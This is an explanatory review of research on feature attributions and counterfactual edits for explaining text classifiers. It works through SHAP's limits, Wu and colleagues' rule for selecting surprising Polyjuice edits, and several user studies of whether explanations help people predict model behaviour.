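The proof is easiest to follow with one feature, where completeness fixes the score as $f(x) - b$, with $b$ the baseline output. Suppose two models both output 0.8 at $x$, but near $x$ one rises and the other falls as the feature increases. Because the class is rich, we can change each model far from $x$, leaving it the same nearby, so that both have a baseline output of 0.5 and a score of 0.3. Any rule that uses only the score must treat the two models alike, so if it answers "rising" with probability $q$, it is right about the first model with probability $q$ and about the second with probability $1 - q$. For several features, we can build models by adding functions of one feature each, and linearity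 lets us apply the same argument to each term.

The theorem shows only that the scores cannot rule out a model for which they fail, not that they fail for most trained models. It doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which are not complete. It concerns behaviour near the input, so the scores still sum to the exact difference in output between the baseline and the input. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows separately that no ranking of correlated features can be at once faithful, complete, and stable when the model is retrained.

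To avoid this problem, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and running the model on inputs that test it. For example, someone who wants to know how a classifier treats "woman" can put "woman" into the text. The number of edits needed depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a share $p$ of the possible edits trigger an error, $n$ random edits find at least one with probability $1 - (1-p)^n$. A 95% chance of finding an error takes about 60 edits when $p$ is 5% and about 3,000 when $p$ is 0.1%.

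Another reply is that the result does not apply to simpler models, because their behaviour in one place constrains their behaviour in another. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for tabular data. It starts with all the models that a user considers possible and that give the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that those models could otherwise produce on a sample of inputs. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, because one can build a tree that makes any predictions on the sample and still has the observed SHAP scores. It becomes informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. Gradients are informative if they are bounded and cannot change too quickly from one input to the next.

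Counterfactuals can also be uninformative. Günther and colleagues show that any finite number of inputs with a different prediction is uninformative for unlimited trees and for continuous functions. The model's predictions at the points in between could be anything. The closest possible counterfactual is informative, because every nearer input must keep the original prediction. But practical search methods cannot guarantee that they have found the closest one.

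An edit can still prove an error. If a classifier labels "It is scary for kids" positive, it is wrong about that sentence, whatever it does elsewhere. The theorem limits the further inference that the classifier misjudges "scary" in general. Its standard is also strict, since an explanation counts as informative only if it excludes some behaviour with certainty. In practice, 50 similar errors are good evidence of a pattern, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of probabilistic reasoning to future work.

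### What a few edits miss

An attribution can also reveal something that edits miss. In the "great, wonderful" example, replacing either word alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so someone who tries only single-word edits may conclude that neither word matters. Yet both contribute, as their Shapley values of 0.25 show. Finding this by editing requires changing both words at once, and a 20-word text has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples of words to try.

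A person who writes edits also has to guess what might matter. Few people testing a classifier of posts about religion would think of changing "Posting" in the message header. LIME scores every word, so it identified this one. This is why several counterfactual generators use attributions to decide where to edit.

Attribution scores also summarise far more of the classifier's behaviour than a few edits can. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) describes SHAP as distilling a model's behaviour on all $2^d$ subsets of $d$ features into one value per feature. Five edits show the classifier's response to only five texts, and a reader can't tell from them how much the edited words contributed to the original prediction.

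Users can also average the absolute scores over a whole dataset to see which features a model relies on overall. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that practitioners commonly discard the features with small averages. Edits are poorly suited to deciding which features to discard, because even if ten replacements leave the prediction unchanged, an eleventh may still flip it.

A small average doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant either. SHAP evaluates the model on combinations of features that may never occur in real data, and the model's outputs on those combinations affect the scores. Günther and colleagues give the extreme case of two features that are always equal in the data. Changing the model's outputs on unequal pairs can then produce almost any SHAP scores without changing any prediction on real inputs.

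## How can surprising counterfactuals be added to a feature attribution?

A feature attribution fits on one line but can mislead. Readers can learn more from a long list of edited texts, but it takes too long to read. Wu and colleagues proposed showing the attribution as a summary, together with a few edits on which the classifier behaves differently from what a reader would expect from the scores. They drew on Miller's observation that people look for explanations that reveal unexpected behaviour.

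Their main example is the pair of questions about a friend with depression, which the classifier labelled as duplicates. They computed SHAP scores for the words in the second question, "How do I help a friend who is in depression?", and compared them with the effects of three edits:

| Edit to the second question | SHAP score of the edited words | New prediction |
|---|---|---|
| friend → woman | Low | Not duplicate |
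| in depression → suicidal | High | Duplicate |
| help → find | Low | Duplicate |

The first two results contradict the scores, which include 0.276 for "depression". The third agrees with them, but Wu and colleagues include it because a reader may not realise that a low score for "help" means, in practice, that the classifier treats finding a depressed friend and helping one as the same question.

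### The selection rule

The rule starts from a pool of Polyjuice edits. It treats the SHAP score $s(t)$ of a word $t$ as the expected change in probability from editing that word, and compares this with the change the edits actually cause.

For an edited text $c$, let $e(c)$ be the set of original words that the edit changes, and let $G_t$ be the group of edits that change $t$. The observed change $D(t)$ and the gap $\Delta(t)$ are

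$$D(t) = \frac{1}{|G_t|+1}\Bigl(s(t) + \sum_{c \in G_t} \frac{|f(x)-f(c)|}{|e(c)|}\Bigr), \qquad \Delta(t) = D(t) - s(t).$$

Dividing by $|e(c)|$ splits the shift in probability equally among the edited words. For example, "in depression → suicidal" changes two words, so each gets half the shift.

The extra $s(t)$ in the average is a smoothing term. It acts like one more edit that behaved exactly as expected. If $m$ edits change the word and their average shift per word is $\bar{d}$, the gap simplifies to

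$$\Delta(t) = \frac{m}{m+1}\bigl(\bar{d} - s(t)\bigr).$$

A word with one edit therefore keeps half of its gap, while a word with nine edits keeps 90%. A single odd result is then less likely to determine the selection.

The rule picks the word with the largest positive gap, whose edits matter more than its score suggests, and the word with the largest negative gap, whose edits matter less. It then needs one edit for each. For the first word, it takes the edit with the highest value of

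$$|f(x) - f(c)| - \sum_{u \in e(c)} s(u),$$

which is the shift in probability minus the total score of the edited words. For the second word, the matching choice is the edit with the lowest value.

### A worked example

Suppose that the original probability of "duplicate" is 0.98 and that Polyjuice has produced five edits (all the numbers in this example are invented):

| Edit | Probability of "duplicate" | Shift | Words changed | Shift per word |
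|---|---|---|---|---|
| friend → woman | 0.20 | 0.78 | 1 | 0.78 |
| friend → colleague | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 |
| help → find | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| in depression → suicidal | 0.94 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.02 |
| depression → trouble | 0.86 | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |

The observed change and the gap for each word are then:

| Word | SHAP score | Observed change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| friend | 0.03 | (0.03 + 0.78 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.28 | +0.25 |
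| help | 0.08 | (0.08 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.05 | −0.03 |
| in | 0.02 | (0.02 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.02 | 0 |
| depression | 0.28 | (0.28 + 0.02 + 0.12) / 3 = 0.14 | −0.14 |

"Friend" has the largest positive gap and "depression" the largest negative one. Changing "friend" to "woman" gives a gap of 0.78 − 0.03 = 0.75, while changing it to "colleague" gives 0.03 − 0.03 = 0. Changing "in depression" to "suicidal" gives 0.04 − 0.30 = −0.26, while changing it to "trouble" gives 0.12 − 0.28 = −0.16. The user therefore sees "woman" and "suicidal" alongside the scores.

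### What the rule leaves out

A surprising edit does not necessarily expose an error, because the rule never uses the correct label. Some readers would say that a question about helping a woman really is different from one about helping a friend, in which case the flip is correct.

The rule finds only errors that contradict the scores, so it can miss clear ones. "Help → find" is the clearest error of the three, since the two questions are clearly not duplicates. But "help" has a low score and the edit has little effect, so the gap between score and effect is small and the rule is unlikely to pick this edit.

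The groups, as defined, also leave out edits that only insert words, such as adding "not", because these change none of the original words. Negative scores are another problem, because the observed change is an absolute value and the SHAP score is not. Taken literally, the formula gives a word with a score of −0.2 a positive gap even if every edit shifts the probability by exactly 0.2. Using the absolute value of the score would fix this.

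A large gap also does not mean that SHAP made a mistake, because its scores are not predictions of what an edit would do. The rule assumes that readers will still treat them as predictions, which is plausible but needs testing on people.

### Testing the selected edits on users

Wu and colleagues tested whether users would learn anything new from the selected edits. They recruited 13 graduate students with experience in model explanation and paid each $20 for an hour. The students all analysed the same duplicate-question classifier.

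In each round, a participant saw a pair of questions, the classifier's prediction and the SHAP scores. The participant could then write up to ten edits and see the prediction for each. On average, they wrote six. After that, the interface disabled the query box and asked the participant to predict the classifier's output on six further edits. These appeared in random order, two from each of three sources:

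- a random choice from Polyjuice's edits
- the selection rule, applied to Polyjuice's edits
- two other graduate students, who had access to the classifier and instructions to write edits that were surprising given the SHAP scores.

An edit is more useful to show if participants make a wrong prediction about it, because seeing it would give them information they lacked. Participants were wrong on 45% (plus or minus 6) of the edits the rule selected, the highest error rate of the three sets of edits. Wu and colleagues also describe the error rate for the expert-written edits as high, but they show the other two rates only in a bar chart and report no statistical test of the differences.

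Experts can easily make a classifier's output hard to predict by writing nonsense, so the researchers also checked the quality of the edits. Edits from all three sources were close to the originals, with a normalised Levenshtein distance of about 0.2, and the rule's were the closest. An independent rater judged 95% of the rule's edits to be probably written by a native speaker, compared with 85% of the experts'. Bad grammar apparently caused some of the surprising outputs on the experts' edits.

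The experts also took 1.5 to 2 hours to write edits for 20 question pairs, or about five minutes per pair. The rule needs no human labour for each pair, but training the generator beforehand took about eight hours on two graphics cards.

### Where the participants looked

The participants' edits suggest that they missed so much because they focused on high-scoring words. Of these edits, 84% changed a word whose score was in the top 15%, which is only one or two words in a ten-word question. They learned little about the other words, including ones like "friend" that had low scores but a large effect.

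Even after replacing a word once, participants could not always predict the effect of a different replacement. One participant changed "help" to "play with", which flipped the prediction to "not duplicate". When the same participant saw "help → find", they expected another flip, but the prediction stayed the same. This result agreed with the SHAP score but still surprised the participant, so a rule based only on SHAP misses some edits that users find surprising.

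Wu (2022), whose dissertation *Interactive AI Model Debugging and Correction* includes the experiment, treats such omissions as a general problem. People who write examples tend to cover the patterns that come to mind first, and a generator can suggest others. But the SHAP display may have made the problem worse in this study by drawing attention to a few words. Every participant saw the scores before writing any edits, so we cannot tell from this study what they would have tried without them.

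### What an error rate of 45% means

The study shows that 13 people with relevant training still lacked some information about this classifier after seeing the scores and experimenting for themselves. It does not show that the selected edits would have improved their later predictions, because nobody took another test after studying those edits. Such a test would need two groups, only one of which sees the selected edits, and both would predict the classifier's output on a set of new edits.

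The 45% error rate also does not measure how poorly the participants understood the classifier overall, because the rule selects edits that contradict the scores. A participant who took the scores literally would get most of these edits wrong, but the participants got 55% right. They may have learned something from their own edits, distrusted the scores, or guessed. Wu and colleagues do not say what the "plus or minus 6" represents, but if it is a standard error or a 95% confidence interval, the result is compatible with guessing.

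The comparison with random Polyjuice edits is therefore more informative than the 45% figure. Both sets came from the same generator, and the selected edits caused more mistakes, so the selection rule seems to work as intended. We can't tell how much it adds without the exact error rate for random edits. The study also tested only one classifier on one task.

Even a real surprise can give the wrong impression of a classifier. In a separate analysis, Wu and colleagues looked at an NLI classifier that labelled the hypothesis "This woman is looking out the window" neutral, given a premise about a woman holding a baby by a window. Changing "is" to "isn't" changed the prediction to contradiction, but changing it to "is not" left it neutral. Anyone who saw only these two edits would conclude that the classifier treats "isn't" and "is not" differently.

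The researchers then generated negated versions of 895 hypotheses that the classifier had correctly labelled neutral. "Not" and "n't" each changed the prediction to contradiction about 43% of the time, so the difference in the first example was not a general pattern. By contrast, replacing a determiner with "no" changed the prediction to contradiction 92.8% of the time. A display that picks the most extreme edits will often contain chance results like the first example, so a user should check a surprising edit on other texts before drawing conclusions from it.

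### The generator does not use the classifier

Madsen and colleagues raise a different objection in their survey. They find it somewhat questionable whether Polyjuice's results are faithful to the classifier, because the classifier only helps to filter the edits. They prefer MiCE in this respect, since the classifier guides its search. They also advise researchers to be careful about justifying one method as both a robustness test and an explanation, because the two purposes can conflict.

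Filtering the edits by the change in prediction makes the selection depend on the classifier, which turns a general set of edits into an explanation of a particular model. The predictions shown next to the edits are also the classifier's actual outputs for those texts, regardless of who wrote the edits.

Wu and colleagues even see the separation as an advantage. They did not train Polyjuice on the target task, so they think it is less likely to repeat patterns already in the task's data and more likely to lead to unexpected discoveries. MiCE looks only for edits that flip the prediction, so it would not return an edit like "suicidal".

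The objection still applies to edits missing from the pool, since a filter cannot select what the generator did not produce. If Polyjuice had not produced "woman" in the worked example, the gap for "friend" would have been zero instead of 0.25, and the word would have looked as unimportant as its score implies. Finding no surprising edit is therefore weak evidence that the scores are reliable.

The pool is also uneven, because Polyjuice's control codes do not cover every kind of change and it produces some changes more often than others, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, in some contexts it produces negative words slightly more often than positive ones. They warn that users may rely on Polyjuice too much and that this imbalance could bias their analysis. Using several generators, or adding edits from a gradient-based search, would reduce this risk, but the gaps would still depend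 on the mixture of edits in the pool.

### Building the edits into the scores

Some later software simply offers both kinds of explanation. *OmniXAI* (2022) describes a library that includes feature attributions and a Polyjuice-based counterfactual method for text classification and question answering. Other methods use counterfactuals to calculate the attribution scores. DiCE, for example, scores each feature by how often the counterfactuals change it.

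*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) instead uses counterfactuals as the reference inputs for SHAP. Each score then measures how much a feature contributes to the difference in model output between the original and inputs with a different prediction. In the worked example, suppose the question with "woman" is the only reference. It differs from the original in one word, so "friend" gets the full difference of 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78 and every other word gets zero.

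This corrects the misleading score for "friend", but the reader still cannot tell that "woman" flips the prediction and "colleague" does not. The paper acknowledges a related limitation, that such scores must be supplemented with information about which way to change a feature. On three public datasets, the method was a better guide to useful changes than existing attribution methods.

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) shows that frequency counts and these modified SHAP scores are equivalent after adjusting for differences such as SHAP's requirement that the scores add up to the model's output.

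### Showing the edits behind the scores

*Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Analyzer, a tool that calculates scores from a set of edited texts and shows those texts in a table below the scores. Ordinary SHAP software also runs the model on many variants of a text, but usually shows only the totals.

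The tool first uses a sentence's grammar to divide it into segments that a user can remove without making the sentence ungrammatical. In "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck", "in the neck" is one segment because removing "in" but keeping "neck" would be ungrammatical. The tool then generates the combinations of segments that form complete sentences. On 5,000 sentences from medicine, law, finance, education and news, it generated about 46 variants per sentence, and a grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the variants.

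These variants are less likely to be out-of-distribution than texts with random words missing. Producing them takes about 0.7 seconds per sentence on a laptop. Cheng and colleagues had planned a comparison with Polyjuice's deletion code, but it returned only a few edits at a time, and running it repeatedly to get a similar number took more than an hour per sentence.

To analyse a language model, the user also defines a yes-or-no test of the model's answer, such as whether the answer contains a certain word. The tool runs the model five times on each variant and records how often the answer passes. It then scores each segment with Kernel SHAP and shows the segments at the top of the table, coloured by score. Each row below shows one variant and its result. The user can sort and filter the rows, or group them by whether certain segments are present.

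The user can find the problem with "woman" only by replacing a segment, not by removing one. The replacement can be the user's own words or one of the language model's suggestions, which include both synonyms and phrases that change the meaning.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary trainee doctor who tests GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on a question about a pregnant woman with a urinary tract infection. The model correctly chooses the drug nitrofurantoin. The segments "burning upon urination" and "at 22 weeks gestation" both have positive scores, which seems reasonable. But the trainee finds 20 variants that contain both segments and for which the model chooses the drug less than half of the time.

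She then replaces "22 weeks" with "38 weeks", when the drug is unsuitable in this example. The model recommends the drug less often but still sometimes recommends it. The positive score for "at 22 weeks gestation" shows that the segment matters, but only the replacement shows that the model does not use the information reliably.

### How users worked with LLM Analyzer

Cheng and colleagues also watched eight people, seven of them familiar with explanation methods, use the tool to analyse GPT-3.5's answer to one question. All eight looked at the coloured scores first. Nearly all then filtered for variants with a different outcome and sorted these by length to find the smallest change that had an effect. One participant found that removing two apparently irrelevant segments made the model answer incorrectly. These observations support using scores as a starting point and edits for closer inspection.

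On a five-point scale, participants rated the tool 4.62 for exploring what would happen if the text changed and 4.38 for finding out how to get a different prediction. They rated it lower for explaining why the model made its prediction (3.75) and for finding which changes would leave the prediction the same (3.62). Two participants had trouble interpreting the SHAP values. Confidence in using the tool averaged 3.50. One participant found the table overwhelming at first, a problem Wu and colleagues had tried to avoid by showing only a few edits.

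In separate interviews, six researchers also gave positive feedback. One said that attributions alone were not enough for users to make decisions and that the concrete examples helped. But these are opinions about usefulness, and the study had no comparison group that saw only scores or only edits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the tool with a small group and not in a real debugging or decision-making task. They also note that the tool's flexibility may add to the user's workload, and they suggest more guidance, such as automatic suggestions. A rule that highlights the most surprising rows could provide some of that guidance.

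## Do these explanations help people predict a classifier's behaviour?

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested simulatability, or how well people can predict a model's output, with and without explanations. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three people and tested ten others twice, for 39 tests and 2,166 predictions in all. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used tabular data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

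### Predictions before and after an explanation

The students took two kinds of test. In forward simulation, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input with its correct label and the model's prediction, and had to predict the output on an edited version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original prediction.

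Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the model was right on half of them, and edits so that half changed the model's prediction. This meant students could not do well just by giving the correct label.

Each test used one of five kinds of explanation:

- LIME scores for five features
- Anchor, a method that finds a rule under which the prediction almost always stays the same, such as "the review contains 'bittersweet'"
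- a prototype, which is a typical example that the model treats as similar to the input
- a decision-boundary explanation, which turns the input step by step into a prediction-flipping counterfactual
- a composite of the other four.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers both kinds of data.

| Explanation | Text, both tests | Tabular data, both tests | Counterfactual simulation |
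|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 | +2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +7.4 ± 9.4 |

Of these gains, only those from LIME on tabular data and from prototypes in counterfactual simulation are statistically significant. Neither would remain significant after a standard correction for the ten comparisons Hase and Bansal made by type of data or the ten they made by type of test. The prototype method is itself a classifier, so students in that group were predicting a different model's outputs. No group repeated the test without explanations, so part of any gain may come from taking the test a second time.

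On text, no explanation clearly helped people predict the classifier's behaviour. But the study was too small to rule out a useful effect, since all five intervals include gains of more than ten points.

The composite was the closest of the five to the display Wu and colleagues later proposed, because it showed attribution scores next to a counterfactual that flips the prediction. But it wasn't a direct test of their idea, because it also included a rule and a prototype, and its counterfactual was the one with the fewest changes rather than the most surprising one.

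In one case, the explanations gave students too little information to predict the effect of an edit reliably. The model labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive and the edited version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", negative. After students saw explanations, only 7 of 13 predictions about this edit were correct. The five words in LIME's explanation all had weights below 0.04, which suggested that no small edit would matter. Anchor's rule required the word "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the edited text. The decision-boundary explanation showed a different edit that flipped the prediction, but students could not easily tell whether the two edits were alike in the ways that affected the model's prediction.

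The edited sentence is also very unnatural English. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that their edits often don't resemble real reviews, so the students were partly predicting how the model handles strange text.

### Four outcomes

Hase and Bansal also asked the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On text, LIME scored highest (4.78), followed by the composite (4.47). These ratings did not indicate whether a student would correctly predict the classifier's output on the edited text. An increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy on text of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

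A study that reports that an explanation "helps" may therefore mean any of four things:

- **Preference:** people rate the explanation as clear, fluent, useful or trustworthy.
- **Confidence:** people feel surer of their own judgements about the model.
- **Prediction on new inputs:** people correctly predict outputs that they have not seen.
- **Finding a real bug:** people identify a fault that the model actually has.

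*Features of Explainability* (2022) cites two earlier studies of counterfactual explanations that also found a gap between ratings and performance.

### Editing reviews to lower a classifier's confidence

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) let participants experiment with the classifier. They recruited 173 crowd workers for a 90-minute study of models that tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get only about 60% of these reviews right, so participants had few preconceptions about which words mattered. The models were a logistic regression on word frequencies, which got 88% right, and a BERT classifier, which got 90% right.

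For each review, participants guessed the classifier's prediction and then had three minutes to lower its confidence by editing the text. They could see the new confidence as they worked. Their edits had to leave the account of the stay unchanged, so they could, for instance, shorten "My husband and I" to "We" but could not add that the staff were unfriendly. In the 20 training reviews, most groups also saw highlights on the words that an attribution method had scored highly. A test review without highlights followed each pair of training reviews.

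Arora and colleagues trained a simpler, linear model to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 further hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. Two groups saw this model's coefficients as highlights, and one of those groups also saw the 20 words the model associated most strongly with each class.

| Classifier | Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Test predictions flipped | Fall in confidence at test (points) |
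|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 |
| Logistic regression | Its own coefficients | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 |
| BERT | Coefficients of the linear imitation | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 |
| BERT | The same coefficients and the word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 |

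No explanation clearly improved people's guesses. This measure may understate what they learned, since it counts guesses from the whole session, including those about the first few reviews.

The word lists helped people manipulate BERT, raising the share of flipped test predictions by 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). The linear model's coefficients alone had a smaller and less certain effect (7.3 points, from −0.8 to 15.4). Integrated gradients helped only while the highlights were visible, and LIME did not help. A likely reason is that highlights show which words matter in one review, while a word list also applies to other reviews.

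For logistic regression, the coefficients increased the fall in confidence by 2.9 points. Arora and colleagues describe this in their text as significant at the 5% level, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, and the interval runs from −0.2 to 6.0.

Participants followed the highlights whether or not they were useful. With LIME, 67% of their first substitutions changed a word with a score in the top fifth, a larger share than with any other method. However, editing the words LIME highlighted did less to reduce the classifier's confidence. The 13 participants in Wu and colleagues' study had also concentrated on high-scoring words.

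Lowering the classifier's confidence is more demanding than rating an explanation, but it doesn't necessarily reveal a bug. If a permitted edit flips the prediction, the classifier depends on wording unrelated to the stay. That dependence may be a fault, or the wording may be a legitimate clue that the review is fake.

### Spotting a faulty model

The study that came closest to testing whether people find a real bug used images rather than text. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) showed 43 people with machine-learning experience two models meant to detect buses and trains. The researchers had trained one on mislabelled images, so that it detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants chose the better model for a station and for individual images. In a separate task, they predicted whether blurring part of an image would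 change a model's prediction.

Some participants saw saliency maps, which are feature attributions that highlight parts of an image. The maps came from SmoothGrad or GradCAM, two standard methods, or from an "oracle" that the researchers designed to point to the right answer. Some groups saw the maps only while studying 32 training examples, and others also saw them while answering.

Participants without maps got 67.8% of the model selections and 56.9% of the blurring questions right. After a correction for multiple comparisons, no group with maps differed significantly from them. Even participants who saw the oracle maps throughout got only 75.6% and 68.1% right. SmoothGrad produced the best result on model selection (80.0%) when people saw it only in training, and the worst (48.9%) when they saw it throughout. With about six people in each group, the study could have detected only large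 effects.

Im and colleagues also asked participants to describe how the models differed. One of the six people without maps mentioned errors on cars, compared with three of the 24 who saw a standard method (SmoothGrad or GradCAM) and five of the 12 who saw the artificial oracle explanations. Only the oracle explanations helped on this question, although the abstract reports that explanations helped users describe the models more accurately. In the blurring task, five of the six people without maps noticed that negative predictions did not change, compared with three of the 24 who saw a standard method. People who saw the standard maps may have missed this simple pattern across the examples because they concentrated on interpreting each map.

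### Words that seem to point the wrong way

An attribution can be accurate and still puzzle readers. In Amazon reviews, "problems" is evidence of a positive review because satisfied customers write "no more problems", and "fit" is evidence of a negative review because people tend to mention fit when a product doesn't fit. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, asked 300 crowd workers to judge which class such words supported in a logistic regression. Each person judged four words using one of six interfaces.

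With no help, participants were right 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Their judgements improved significantly when they saw either a pie chart of the positive and negative training reviews containing the word, or a list of typical phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". A list of full example reviews did not significantly improve their judgements on its own. Participants did best when they saw the pie chart with either phrases or reviews.

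People who saw only the pie chart gave more correct answers than those with no help, but they did not find it significantly more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. They also struggled to describe situations where the word would carry that sentiment. Adding phrases or reviews improved the ratings. No interface significantly increased participants' confidence.

The pie chart makes the answer easy to guess, since a word that is more common in positive reviews usually has a positive coefficient. Participants also judged individual words rather than predicting the classifier's output on new reviews. The study therefore supports showing a numerical summary together with concrete text, but it doesn't show that this improves predictions about whole texts.

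### Confidence without much accuracy

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) found the opposite pattern, in which confidence rose much more than accuracy. They showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and asked them to predict its answer to an edited question, with and without GPT-4's explanation of the original answer. The explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700.

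Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail in the explanation that did not determine the model's answer. Because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would call police work dangerous. The model wrote these explanations in prose, but a word highlighted by a feature attribution could mislead a reader in the same way.

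The kind of edit also affected the result. Accuracy rose from 76% to 82% when the edited question added background facts, but fell from 56% to 54% when GPT-3.5 wrote the edit.

### Which counterfactuals readers prefer

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, measured only preference. They used a classifier that labels sentences from the US central bank as hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. They used three generators to try to change its prediction: Polyjuice; PPLM, which steers a language model towards the target class; and RELITC, which masks words chosen by an attribution method and refills them.

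Native English speakers recruited online gave 1,500 fluency ratings for edits of 100 sentences. Central bank employees rated edits of five of these sentences for fluency and plausibility (whether the text suited the field and the target class). All ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Generator | Edit distance | Flip rate | Lay fluency, 100 sentences | Expert fluency, 5 sentences | Expert plausibility, 5 sentences |
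|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPLM | 0.69 | 51% | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |
| Polyjuice | 0.31 | 34% | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| RELITC | 0.14 | 74% | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |

Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that both groups prefer small changes, but the lay ratings support this only weakly. Polyjuice's edits were more than twice as large as RELITC's but scored almost the same, and the correlation between edit distance and fluency was −0.21. Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, was almost uncorrelated with the lay ratings (−0.06).

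Experts noticed faults that fluency ratings don't measure. For example, RELITC edited "the expansion in economic activity is still robust" to describe "the impact of the response" as robust instead. The new sentence is grammatical, but the experts found it unclear what it was meant to signal. They rated Polyjuice's edits the most plausible, although these flipped the fewest predictions. No generator reached the midpoint of the plausibility scale.

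Other recent studies also focus on preference. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) surveyed about 200 people and found that the best predictors of satisfaction were trust in the explanation and whether the suggested change seemed feasible. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared highlighted words with written explanations for a detector of fake reviews. Participants described the highlights as incomplete, unhelpful or even misleading, and said the detail in the written explanations increased their trust. Given Hong and Roth's result, greater trust is not a reason to expect better predictions.

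### Comparing attributions with counterfactuals

Two recent experiments showed attributions and counterfactuals to different groups, so they cannot show whether people benefit from seeing both. Neither experiment used text. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores, ordinary counterfactuals, counterfactuals that give a range of values, and no explanation. Compared with no explanation, only the counterfactuals with ranges significantly improved both how well participants understood the model and how much trust they showed in it. A range may help because it covers many inputs, while an ordinary counterfactual describes only one.

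In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), which used loan applications, participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than feature-based ones, but six participants called the counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.

### Why the results differ

The main studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference explains their results:

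| Study | Participants | Could query the model | Outcomes measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hase and Bansal | 32 students | No | Preference, prediction |
| Arora and colleagues | 173 crowd workers | Yes | Prediction, lowering confidence by editing |
| Im and colleagues | 43 people with machine-learning experience | No | Prediction, choosing and describing a faulty model |
| Qu and colleagues | 300 crowd workers | No | Preference, confidence, judging a word's effect |
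| Hong and Roth | 28 volunteers | No | Confidence, prediction |
| Dobiczek and colleagues | Lay readers and central bank employees | No | Preference |

How much an explanation can add depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed experiments in which people judged the correct label themselves with a model's help. In detecting fake reviews, which people do badly alone, all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. But one kind highlighted random words, so better decisions do not prove that people learned anything from the scores. In sentiment analysis, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people could already work out.

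The type of model matters because a linear model has one fixed weight per word, which a reader can apply to any text. A word's effect in BERT depends on its context, so its score in one review is a poor guide to its effect in another. The linear imitation of BERT probably helped because it summarised tendencies that hold across many reviews. It may also matter whether an explanation highlights sentences or single words. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a language model in place of human readers and found that naming the most important sentence improved its predictions by 10 to 17 points, while naming single words made almost no difference.

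The evidence on expertise is weak because none of these studies compared experts and novices on the same prediction task. Im and colleagues found no measurable gain from machine-learning experience among their participants. Subject knowledge helped the central bank employees spot misused terms, but that is a judgement about the edited text, not the classifier.

When people can query the model, an explanation has to add to what they learn by querying. Arora and colleagues' participants made 7.5 edits per review on average, so they saw the classifier's output on about 225 texts. The control group could experiment too, so the study measured the effect of adding highlights to experimentation, not the effect of experimentation itself.

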